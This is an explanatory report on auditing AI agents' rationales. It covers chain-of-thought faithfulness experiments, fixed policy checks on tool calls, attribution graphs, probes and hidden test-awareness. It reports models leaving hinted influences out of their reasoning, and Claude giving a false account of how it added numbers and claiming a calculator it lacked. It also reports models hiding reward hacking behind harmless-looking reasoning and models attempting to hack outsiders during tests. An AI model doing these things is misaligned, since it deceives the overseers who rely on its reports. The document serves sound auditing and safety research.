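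The typed-choice judge allowed the action in all 40 requests without a date, with or without the rationale. Once the offer had expired, it allowed 18 of 20 requests when given the rationale and 1 of 20 when not. The generative judge blocked all 40 requests after expiry. It did less well on the 40 requests without a date, allowing 20, asking for review in three and running out of space before giving a verdict in the other 17.

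The experiment can't establish that the agent persuaded the typed-choice judge to approve an expired offer, because deleting the rationale also removed any facts it contained and shortened the input. The judge may have relied on one of those facts, or may have found the date more easily in a shorter text. Both moments also came from a single task that Khatchadourian had picked because something looked wrong. To isolate persuasion, an experimenter would have to keep the facts and the length the same and change only whether the text argued for approval.

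A study of everyday questions comes closer to that design. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to rate how plausible an answer was on a scale from 1 to 5, with and without a short argument written by another model. Among OpenAI's models, an argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by about one point on average, and an argument against a right answer lowered its rating by about 1.7. Both arguments made the input longer but moved the ratings in opposite directions, so length alone can't explain the effect. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o, and there was no written policy that settled the questions. The study makes persuasion a plausible explanation of the referral result but doesn't confirm it.

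A bank can reduce the risk without knowing the explanation. It can keep the rationale in the trace for auditors and withhold it from the judge, as long as the judge gets any facts it needs directly from the tools. The trace should also contain the exact text the judge read, because otherwise an approval made with the rationale looks identical to one made without it. Someone with Jev's weights might find out how the rationale affected the verdict. For this rule, though, a line of code that compares today's date with the cut-off would block the request every time.

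### Rules that the agent cannot override

Some recent systems put as much of the policy as possible into code of that kind. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested one on 278 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. They turned part of each company's written policy into rules, 45 in all, which govern 43 tools. In the shop, for example, an agent may change an order only if the customer owns it, the agent has already looked up its status and the customer has confirmed the change. Before any tool call runs, the software applies this test:

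allow = (at least one permission applies) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no error occurred)

The rules are in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sankar and colleagues proved that the software returns "allow" only when the rules, as written, are satisfied. This evidence of which rule ran is about as strong as such evidence can be. The guarantee still depends on accurate data about the customer and the order, and on every consequential call going through the check.

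Agents running on five Qwen models carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid without the system, and none with it. The zero follows from the design, since the software never runs a call that fails the test. In the same study, ToolSafe, a guard that uses a model to inspect each call, reduced the number of runs with a forbidden change from 28 to 22 out of 1,390, a difference that could be due to chance.

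How many tasks the agents completed depended on the feedback they received after a refusal. Agents without the system succeeded in 72.7% of runs. Success fell to 68.9% when the software reported only that a call had not gone through. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, which is not significantly lower than without the system. Shop tasks had the largest drop, at 7.9 percentage points even with hints. The system should add little delay. *Sapien* (2026), a study of a similar system, measured less than a millisecond for each fixed check and 15 to 45 milliseconds for the software that intercepts and logs the call.

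The gaps are mostly in what the rules cover and in the facts the software relies on. Sankar and colleagues left out parts of the policy, such as when an agent may hand a customer over to a person. The system checks only tool calls, so an agent can still mislead a customer in a written reply. Its checks also depend on whether the customer agreed to a change. In the experiments, a separate model inferred this from the conversation and was sometimes wrong, in one case omitting the customer's limit on the payment. The system then applied the rule correctly to a false input, and an auditor would have to read the conversation to notice the error.

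Fixed rules can be wrong too. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four simple checks to an airline simulation whose tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that breaks policy. Without the checks, 78% of failures by an agent using GPT-4o mini produced no error message, so the trace gave no sign of trouble. The checks raised the agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with different random seeds found almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2 the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test. Almost all of the gain with GPT-4o mini came from a check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call, while another check was right only 5% of the time.

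Their software also lets the call go ahead if a check crashes, so that a bug doesn't block legitimate work. LEANGUARD refuses the call instead. Refusal is clearly better for a €48,000 transfer, since a delayed payment is much easier to put right than one sent to a fraudster. Either way, the bank's trace has to record the crash, or an auditor will mistake an unchecked action for one that passed.

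## Experiments that test whether written reasoning names the real influence

A bank can keep an agent's stated rationale out of its permission checks, but auditors will still read it. If the agent writes that it proposed a €48,000 transfer because the amount matched a planned purchase, they will want to know whether the planned purchase influenced the proposal. Researchers usually study this by planting an influence, such as a hint, in the model's input and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. Models often leave it out, but how often varies greatly with the model, the hint and the scoring method, so auditors can't use a published rate to decide how far to trust a particular rationale.

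### The hint experiment

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

Suppose researchers ask 500 questions and the model switches to the hinted answer on 120 of them. If its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 48 of those cases, the acknowledgement rate is 40%. In the other 72, the reasoning gives other grounds for the hinted answer. The researchers leave out the remaining 380 because nothing shows that the hint affected them.

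Some of the 120 switches may not be caused by the hint, since a model's answers can vary between runs. If 12 of the 72 switches where the reasoning didn't mention the hint would have happened without it, those 12 should be excluded, and the correct acknowledgment rate is 48/108, or 44%. Researchers can estimate this error by asking each question several times, with and without the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version with no written hint, in which Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options.

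Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the method, using six kinds of hint, to models trained to write long chains of thought before answering. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. In a further experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained models with rewards for using the hints. The models used the hints more, but mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

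### Newer models and different ways of marking

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 exam questions and 41,832 model calls. The written hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size poorly predicted the rate.

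Young also marked the same chains of thought in a second way, by searching for telltale words and sending the unclear cases to three other judge models. The results differed a great deal for some hints:

| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by word search and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
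| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags list this as the correct answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint probably comes from what counts as an acknowledgement. The word search counts any mention of a professor's view, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a model mentions the professor's opinion, says it will work out the problem itself and then gives the professor's answer, the word search would count that as an acknowledgement but the judge might not. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest rate of the 12 models by the second method and ranked seventh by the first. Young did not have people label a sample, so it is hard to say which method is more accurate.

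Acknowledgement rates for the same model also vary between studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study, 59% in one by Chua and Evans that Barez and colleagues cite, and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition, and that the model may have changed since Anthropic tested it. A bank therefore cannot rely on a single published rate for a model.

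In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) gave two fairly small models graduate-level science questions with hints, then had four judge models read the cases in which the answer changed. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%.

Models also give misleading reasons when the input contains no planted hint, as is the case for most real inputs. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. At least one of those arguments must be wrong, and the researchers attribute the pattern to an unstated bias towards one answer. A reader who saw only one of the arguments would have had little reason to suspect the bias.

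### Thinking text and final answers

Many recent models produce a long stretch of reasoning, often called thinking, and a shorter answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) used almost the same sample as before, 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint, and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint.

| Thinking text | Final answer | Cases | Share |
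|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint | Mentions the hint | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Mentions the hint | Does not | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Does not | Mentions the hint | 48 | 0.5% |
| Does not | Does not | 1,236 | 11.8% |

In an extreme example, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its thinking text in 93% of its 819 cases, but never in its final answer.

In *Lie to Me*, Young describes such gaps as models recognising the hint and then suppressing it. The answer format could also explain at least some of them. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply with a letter and a line of support will leave out most of the earlier reasoning, whether or not it mentions the hint. The word lists are also broad enough to include "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning about something else, so the share of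 thinking texts that acknowledged the hint is probably lower than the table suggests.

A trace that stores only the final answer will lose most of the model's written acknowledgements of what influenced its answer. For record-keeping, the size of that loss matters more than the explanation for it. A bank should save the thinking text whenever its vendor supplies it, and record when the vendor supplies only a summary or nothing.

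### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

Besides hint experiments, which test whether the reasoning names an influence, other experiments test whether the reasoning itself influences the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tampered with the reasoning in four ways, mostly using a model with 175 billion weights that answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

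In one experiment, researchers cut the model's written reasoning short and made it answer from what was left. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after six, the last five sentences probably did not determine it. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

*LIFT* (2025) gives a formula for the effect of a cut. For a question q, reasoning steps r₁ to rₙ and a final answer a, the effect of removing step i and everything after it is

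effect = log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives the answer. If the probability is 0.9 with all the steps and 0.3 with only the first two, the effect of cutting from step 3 is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. An effect near zero means that the earlier steps had already settled the answer.

Next, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the model's written reasoning and had it continue. In one problem, 30% of a fictional population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. It had clearly used the altered step, although the correct figure was still in the question.

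They also had a language model reword the reasoning, in case the exact phrasing carried information that a human reader would miss. Accuracy stayed about the same. Finally, they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which give the model extra computing time but no content. The dots did not improve accuracy. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which some models did benefit from such filler, particularly after special training.

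| Test | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | The model relied on the missing steps | The model had settled on its answer, or could reach it without those steps |
| Insert a mistake | The model used the altered step | The model ignored or corrected the mistake |
| Reword the reasoning | The exact wording may have mattered | A hidden code in the wording is unlikely |
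| Replace it with dots | The content mattered | The model did not need the content |

Barez and colleagues point out that tampering with a chain of thought may produce text unlike anything the model would write, and the model may then behave oddly for that reason alone. Cutting text avoids most of this problem because what remains is the model's own writing.

Even reasoning that passes all these tests can omit an important influence. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that the tests can detect when a model relies on its chain of thought, but cannot guarantee that the text contains all the relevant computation. Jia and colleagues make the distinction precise by separating three properties. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer:

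- Sufficiency means that H(A | C) is low, so someone who reads only the reasoning has little uncertainty about the answer.
- Completeness means that I(P; A | C) is close to zero, so for someone who has read the reasoning, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer.
- Necessity means that changing the reasoning changes the answer.

The bank agent might write "the amount matches a planned purchase, so release" before it acts. That reasoning is sufficient because anyone can predict the release from it. It is incomplete if the agent releases more often when the file contains the remark that the client hates delays, even among files with identical reasoning. Hint experiments test for this gap. Experiments that cut parts of the reasoning or insert mistakes into it test whether the reasoning is necessary for the decision.

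The rationale in line 7 of the bank's trace cannot pass a test of necessity, because the agent wrote it after the payment had gone out. The same is true of every explanation an agent writes when asked about an earlier action, including the PocketOS confession. An auditor therefore needs to know when the agent wrote each rationale, as well as what it contains.

### Reasoning on easy and hard tasks

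Lanham and colleagues found that models relied on their written reasoning far more in some tasks than in others, and that larger models relied on it less in most of the tasks studied. The researchers suspected that models depend on the written steps when they cannot easily solve a task without them.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this more directly. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. It could carry on as if the error were not there, point out the error and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a model with nine billion weights:

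| Questions | Normal accuracy | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the errors in the maths problems were altered numbers and the others were false statements, but difficulty evidently mattered much more than the type of error. To separate the two effects, Jia and Mu put altered numbers into a harder kind of arithmetic, and the model followed the error 64.5% of the time. False statements in the school maths problems misled it only 6.5% of the time. Among the exam subjects, which all had the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a set of questions about global facts.

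Two people checked 500 of the results and found that the automatic marking had overcounted how often the model followed an error in the hard puzzles. In a random sample, they put that rate at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic marking. Their rates were 15% for the exam questions and zero for school maths, so the ranking of the three tasks stayed the same, but the gaps between them were smaller.

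A Llama model of similar size showed the same pattern. A DeepSeek model trained for reasoning followed far fewer errors, at most 16.8% in any group, and the rate did not rise steadily with difficulty. None of the models had more than nine billion weights, and it is uncertain whether the result holds for much larger ones. Difficulty also depends on the model. The bank's alert requires a name search, a comparison of two numbers and some judgement about a customer. A strong model may be able to decide on a release before writing anything, in which case its written reasoning would reveal little about what caused that decision.

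In a related result, Emmons and colleagues found in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models concealed their use of hints mostly on easy tasks. Dhoot repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families and reported the results in a forum post, *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. Simple hints gave an answer directly, and complex hints required a calculation before the model could use them. For every model, the rate of following simple hints without disclosing them was higher than the rate of picking the same answer by chance. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for the much newer GPT-5.5. The models followed complex hints hardly more often than chance.

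This supports the idea that a model cannot easily do a long calculation without writing some of it down. But the models rarely followed the complex hints, so the replication provides few cases for judging whether their reasoning would disclose a complex hint that affected the answer.

### The steps that look important

An auditor who accepts that some of the reasoning mattered still has to work out which parts. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared the steps that looked important with the steps that changed the outcome. They measured importance in much the same way as Shah's software measures the effect of an agent's decisions. For a step a that follows the text s, the importance is

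A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The researchers sampled 50 continuations from just before the step and 50 from just after it. V is the share of the "before" continuations that reach the model's original answer, and Q is the same share for the "after" continuations.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two remarks about possible errors. In the first, it said it might have made a mistake in the problem setup and would check again. This did not change its chance of reaching the final answer. In the second, it questioned the coordinates of point A, which led it to find a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. Little in the wording shows which remark mattered.

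In one set of maths answers, only 1.8% of the steps clearly shifted the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues asked language models to identify these steps from the text. The best model did better than guessing, but a perfect judge could have scored roughly nine times as high, even allowing for measurement noise. Judges with special training did much better on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, where 55% to 60% of the few steps they ranked highest were consequential, compared with 8% to 16% for reasoning that ended in a right answer. The study used no human readers, who might do better or worse, and most of the results come from a model with 1.7 billion weights.

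The researchers also applied their measure to a hint experiment. They gave the model 100 accounts of everyday moral disputes, with and without a cue that the person telling the story was not in the wrong. The model agreed with this view 37% of the time without the cue and 95% with it. The share of chains of thought containing at least one step that mattered fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. The cue had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began, so even a sentence that mentioned the cue usually had no further effect. A model can therefore correctly acknowledge an influence in reasoning that did nothing to produce the answer.

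### Explanation versus monitoring

Barez and colleagues conclude from evidence of this kind that chains of thought are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". They object to people using chains of thought as explanations without testing them. They require a faithful explanation to meet four conditions: its steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, they must include every critical cause, and they must follow sound standards of reasoning. They do not require it to describe every internal calculation.

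To measure how common this is, the study used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain-of-thought methods. In 217 of them (21.7%), a method or safety argument would fail if the written reasoning did not reflect what the model had done. Among medical papers, the share was 14 of 35. An earlier version of the study, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), reported an average of 25%, so the exact figure depends on the method. GPT-4o saw only extracts, and the newest paper dates from June 2025. The survey is reasonable evidence that relying on written reasoning in this way was common, but it cannot show whether researchers have become more careful since.

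Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint experiments confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one, because any short text has to leave out some of what happened in the network. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting, so text that omitted the hint could still affect the answer.

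They also argue that a model will often mention the hint if it gets more attempts. From n samples that followed the hint, of which c mention it, they estimate the chance that at least one of k samples mentions it:

chance = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. For the professor hint, one small model reached almost 90% with 16 attempts.

A model can score well while rarely mentioning the hint, which weakens this argument. If only 4 of 40 samples mention it, the formula gives an 88% chance of finding at least one mention among 16, which is almost as high as the score of the model in the study. Zaman and Srivastava answer that extra samples barely raised the score for two subtler hints, which they take as a sign that the method can tell incomplete reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. But scores would also stay flat if the models almost never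 mentioned those hints. In any case, an investigator has only one trace of the original decision, and it may omit a hint that other runs mention.

Zaman and Srivastava's best evidence comes from swapping reasoning between runs. They gave the model the question without the hint, together with the reasoning it had written when the hint was present. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with the reasoning written without the hint and 40% with the swapped reasoning. The rise of 30 percentage points is the part of the hint's effect that passes through the text, even if the text never mentions the hint. They found such an effect for all three of their main models with the professor hint. Their automatic judge was poor at spotting mentions of the hint, with a precision of 36%, but two of their other tests gave similar results when they excluded every text that contained the hint's words.

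The experiment shows that written reasoning can affect a model's answer even when it omits a hint. But an auditor who reads that reasoning can still miss what led to it. If a customer's foreign-sounding name leads an agent to write an argument for holding a payment, that argument may well cause the hold, yet the auditor would not learn about the name from reading it.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. Its experiments suggest that it might. Complete faithfulness is a very high bar, and METR instead treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model with memory and planning. A model that needs the scratchpad for a complicated plan will tend to leave traces of the plan there.

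Researchers call this property monitorability, and it differs from faithfulness. A monitor that reads the reasoning and flags 85 of 100 runs with misconduct and 5 of 100 without it would be useful even if the reasoning left out many other influences. A chain of thought could also describe most of a decision accurately but omit the one fact the monitor needed. OpenAI researchers tried to measure monitorability in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) and, according to Young's summary, found significant variation between model families.

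In earlier work at OpenAI, which Barez and colleagues describe, Baker and colleagues monitored the reasoning of models in training and found that they were reward hacking. This means exploiting flaws in a test to earn a high score without doing the task properly. When the researchers also rewarded the models for reasoning that satisfied the monitor, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept cheating. A company that buys a model should therefore ask whether the developer rewarded it for reasoning that satisfied a monitor, because harmless-looking reasoning is then much weaker evidence that the model behaved well.

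### The value of a rationale in a trace

If a rationale doesn't mention a possible influence, that is weak evidence that the influence was absent. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the remark about delays influenced the bank's agent, and that the agent would never cite a remark that had no effect. If models acknowledge such influences 70% of the time, a rationale that omits the remark lowers the probability that it had an effect from 50% to 23%. If they acknowledge them only 25% of the time, the probability falls only to 43%. Both rates come from experiments that planted hints in exam questions, and nobody has established the rate for a bank's alerts.

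An explicit mention is more useful. If the agent wrote "the client hates delays, so release now" before it acted, the bank has good reason to examine other cases with similar remarks and to re-run this one without the remark. But the mention alone does not prove that the remark changed the outcome, as the moral disputes showed.

A reviewer can also check claims in an agent's rationale against the rest of the trace. Barez and colleagues argue that people's explanations in critical fields are easier to trust partly because others can check them against documents, while chains of thought often go unchecked. In a full trace, the sanctions result can confirm that the search found no match, and the customer profile can confirm that the client had planned a purchase. But neither record can confirm that those facts led the agent to its decision.

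## What reading a model's internals adds to its written reasoning

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for the cause of a decision in the model's activations instead of relying on its written reasons. They have found models giving false accounts of their reasoning, and have sometimes confirmed that an account was right. Most of this work covers short, simple tasks, and some of its findings could also have been made from the text alone.

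### Building an attribution graph

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. A single neuron in such a model usually takes part in many unrelated calculations, so a list of active neurons explains little. The researchers instead drew attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the intermediate steps between a prompt and one piece of output. They worked in five steps:

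1. They trained a more readable network, the replacement model, to imitate the original model's neurons. It has 30 million units called features, and only a few are active at a time.
2. They ran a prompt and calculated how strongly each active feature promoted or suppressed the others and the output.
3. They deleted the features that contributed little.
4. They labelled the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them, and grouped similar ones by hand.
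5. They returned to the original model, weakened or strengthened a group of features, and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model rather than Claude itself. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude and activated the California features, it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Claude used Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

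Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing*, which describes the method, that the replacement model replaces only the parts of the original that process information at each position in the text. It keeps the original's attention mechanism, which moves information from one position to another.

### Two routes to 95

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph contained two parallel paths. One added something near 36 to something near 60 and estimated the sum as near 92. The other used only the last digits, with a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table: 6 + 9 ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was Claude's answer.

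The researchers then asked Claude how it got the answer. It replied that it added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the graph showed no sign of it. The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where they asked this question, and found the same features as before. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

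The feature for 6 + 9 was also active outside arithmetic exercises, when Claude predicted the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The label therefore describes the feature's effect quite well, at least for these sums.

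Someone who only wants to know whether 95 is correct can add the numbers, so the false explanation does them no harm. But it would mislead an engineer trying to predict Claude's mistakes, who would test sums with a lot of carrying when the weak point might be the rough estimate.

### A derivation that started from the answer

In a harder problem, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, so the answer was 4. Claude cannot directly calculate that cosine, and the graph showed that it had divided the user's 4 by the 5 in the problem and presented the result as the cosine.

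The researchers checked this by suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5, which moved Claude's answer away from 0.8. They also changed the user's suggested answer, and Claude wrote a derivation that ended at the new one. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate, it took the square root of 64 and got 8 regardless of the user's suggestion.

When nobody suggested an answer to the cosine problem, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, but the researchers could not rule out that their method had missed one.

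Much of this could be detected without examining the internals. A counterfactual re-run with a different suggested answer needs only text, and a trace with no calculator call would show that the claim about the calculator was false. Barez and colleagues sort failures of written reasoning by whether detecting them requires the internals. They propose changing a hint to find concealed reliance on it, and reading the steps carefully to find errors that the model silently corrects. They put shortcuts like the one in the addition example in a separate category that only access to the internals can reveal, because the written explanation can be coherent and consistent with the answer.

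For the cosine problem, the graph added information about how the suggestion affected Claude's reasoning. It didn't show why Claude used the suggestion at all, because that depends on attention, which the method takes as given. The researchers also chose the problem with a clear idea of what they would find, an advantage that someone investigating an unexplained incident would not have.

Internals can support a model's explanation as well as refute it. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked Claude which other symptom to ask about. Claude chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before Claude had written the word, with the strongest input from her pregnancy and the next strongest from her blood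 pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude asked instead about decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder disease. Its choice evidently did depend on preeclampsia, the main reason it had given. In another case, a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, Claude asked about chest pain, and the researchers couldn't tell from the graph of its internal features whether it had weighed up the possible diagnoses.

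### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

Attribution graphs take a lot of work, so many researchers use activation probes instead. A probe is a small statistical model trained to predict something from activations, such as the answer a model will eventually give. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and GPT-OSS-120B to find out how early in a chain of thought the final answer becomes predictable.

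They compared the probe with two other methods. In forced answering, they cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an answer immediately, much as Lanham and colleagues had. They also used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor to read the reasoning so far and judge whether the model had indicated a final answer.

On general exam questions, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, well before the monitor could. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and mostly improved together. The researchers measured the mismatch between two methods as the difference in how fast their accuracy rose during the reasoning.

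| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, exam questions | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, science questions | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, exam questions | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science questions | 0.227 | 0.185 |

In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to exam questions, the probe started out at least 90% confident in the final answer, and its confidence never dropped. In one of these responses, to a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

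Other reasoning clearly contributed to the answer. In a question about the programming language Python, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right for version 2. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the question was about version 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were about half as common per step in responses where the probe's confidence was high throughout. The researchers found no consistent order between such remarks and the changes in the activations.

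A probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but it doesn't prove that the model uses that information. Forced answering, which cuts the reasoning short and asks the model for an answer, provides some of the missing evidence because the model itself gives the answer. It also showed the same difference between easy and hard questions without anyone reading an activation, so a firm could run much of this experiment on a rented model if the vendor allowed forced answering.

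Trained probes take little compute to run, so they are practical for live use. When DeepSeek-R1 was stopped as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, it used 68% fewer tokens on exam questions and kept 97% of its accuracy.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning

Written reasoning can also mislead in ways that don't involve an early answer. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) introduced VERITAS, a method that tries to detect unfaithful reasoning in general. It uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce later.

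The researchers compared the activations behind faithful and unfaithful chains of thought for the same questions, at each layer, or stage of the network's calculation, and at several points in the reasoning. Then they identified the words most closely associated with the difference. In faithful reasoning, words about the context of the question stayed prominent, and words about checking became more common towards the end. In unfaithful reasoning, the context words faded early, and words about explaining and reporting became prominent instead. A simple statistical classifier used these patterns to classify new chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful.

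Researchers tested VERITAS on five sets of questions with versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the method's accuracy on faithful chains and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | VERITAS | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 74.9% | 65.5%, from tracing how the likely answer changes during the reasoning |
| Llama 3.1 | 73.7% | 64.4%, from a probe on activations at the end of the reasoning |

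A language model that judged only the text averaged 57.5% on Qwen3. Reading the internals therefore helped a good deal, but VERITAS's advantage over simpler internal methods varied. On one set of questions, VERITAS scored 85.2% and an ordinary probe scored 81.9%. On difficult biology questions, a version of VERITAS that used fewer of the patterns scored only 60.3%.

An accuracy of 75% is too low to establish that a particular rationale is unfaithful. Suppose 20 of a bank's 100 rationales are unfaithful and the detector classifies 75% of each kind correctly. It will flag 15 of the unfaithful ones and 20 of the 80 faithful ones, so most of its 35 warnings will be false alarms. It could still help the bank choose which cases to re-run. The detector also learned from examples labelled by people or other tests, so it can repeat their mistakes.

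### Unstated suspicions of being tested

During safety tests, developers also use interpretability to look for things that a model doesn't mention. A British test described in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) shows why this is needed. The models took 19 actions to try to hack outsiders, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The testers knew what the models did, but were not yet sure when the models understood that their actions were real. If the models thought the whole scenario was fictional, their conduct is weaker evidence of what they would do elsewhere.

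Anthropic analysed activations for such suspicions before it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that part of the system card, the analysis indicated that the model privately considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. The results for individual turns in the conversations show how rarely it wrote this down:

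| Sign that the model suspected a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Someone who read only the text would have found the suspicion in 1.1% of turns. The activations revealed it in another 6.5%. But the activation method clearly detected the suspicion in only about a quarter of the turns where the model had stated it in writing, so it works best as an addition to reading the text.

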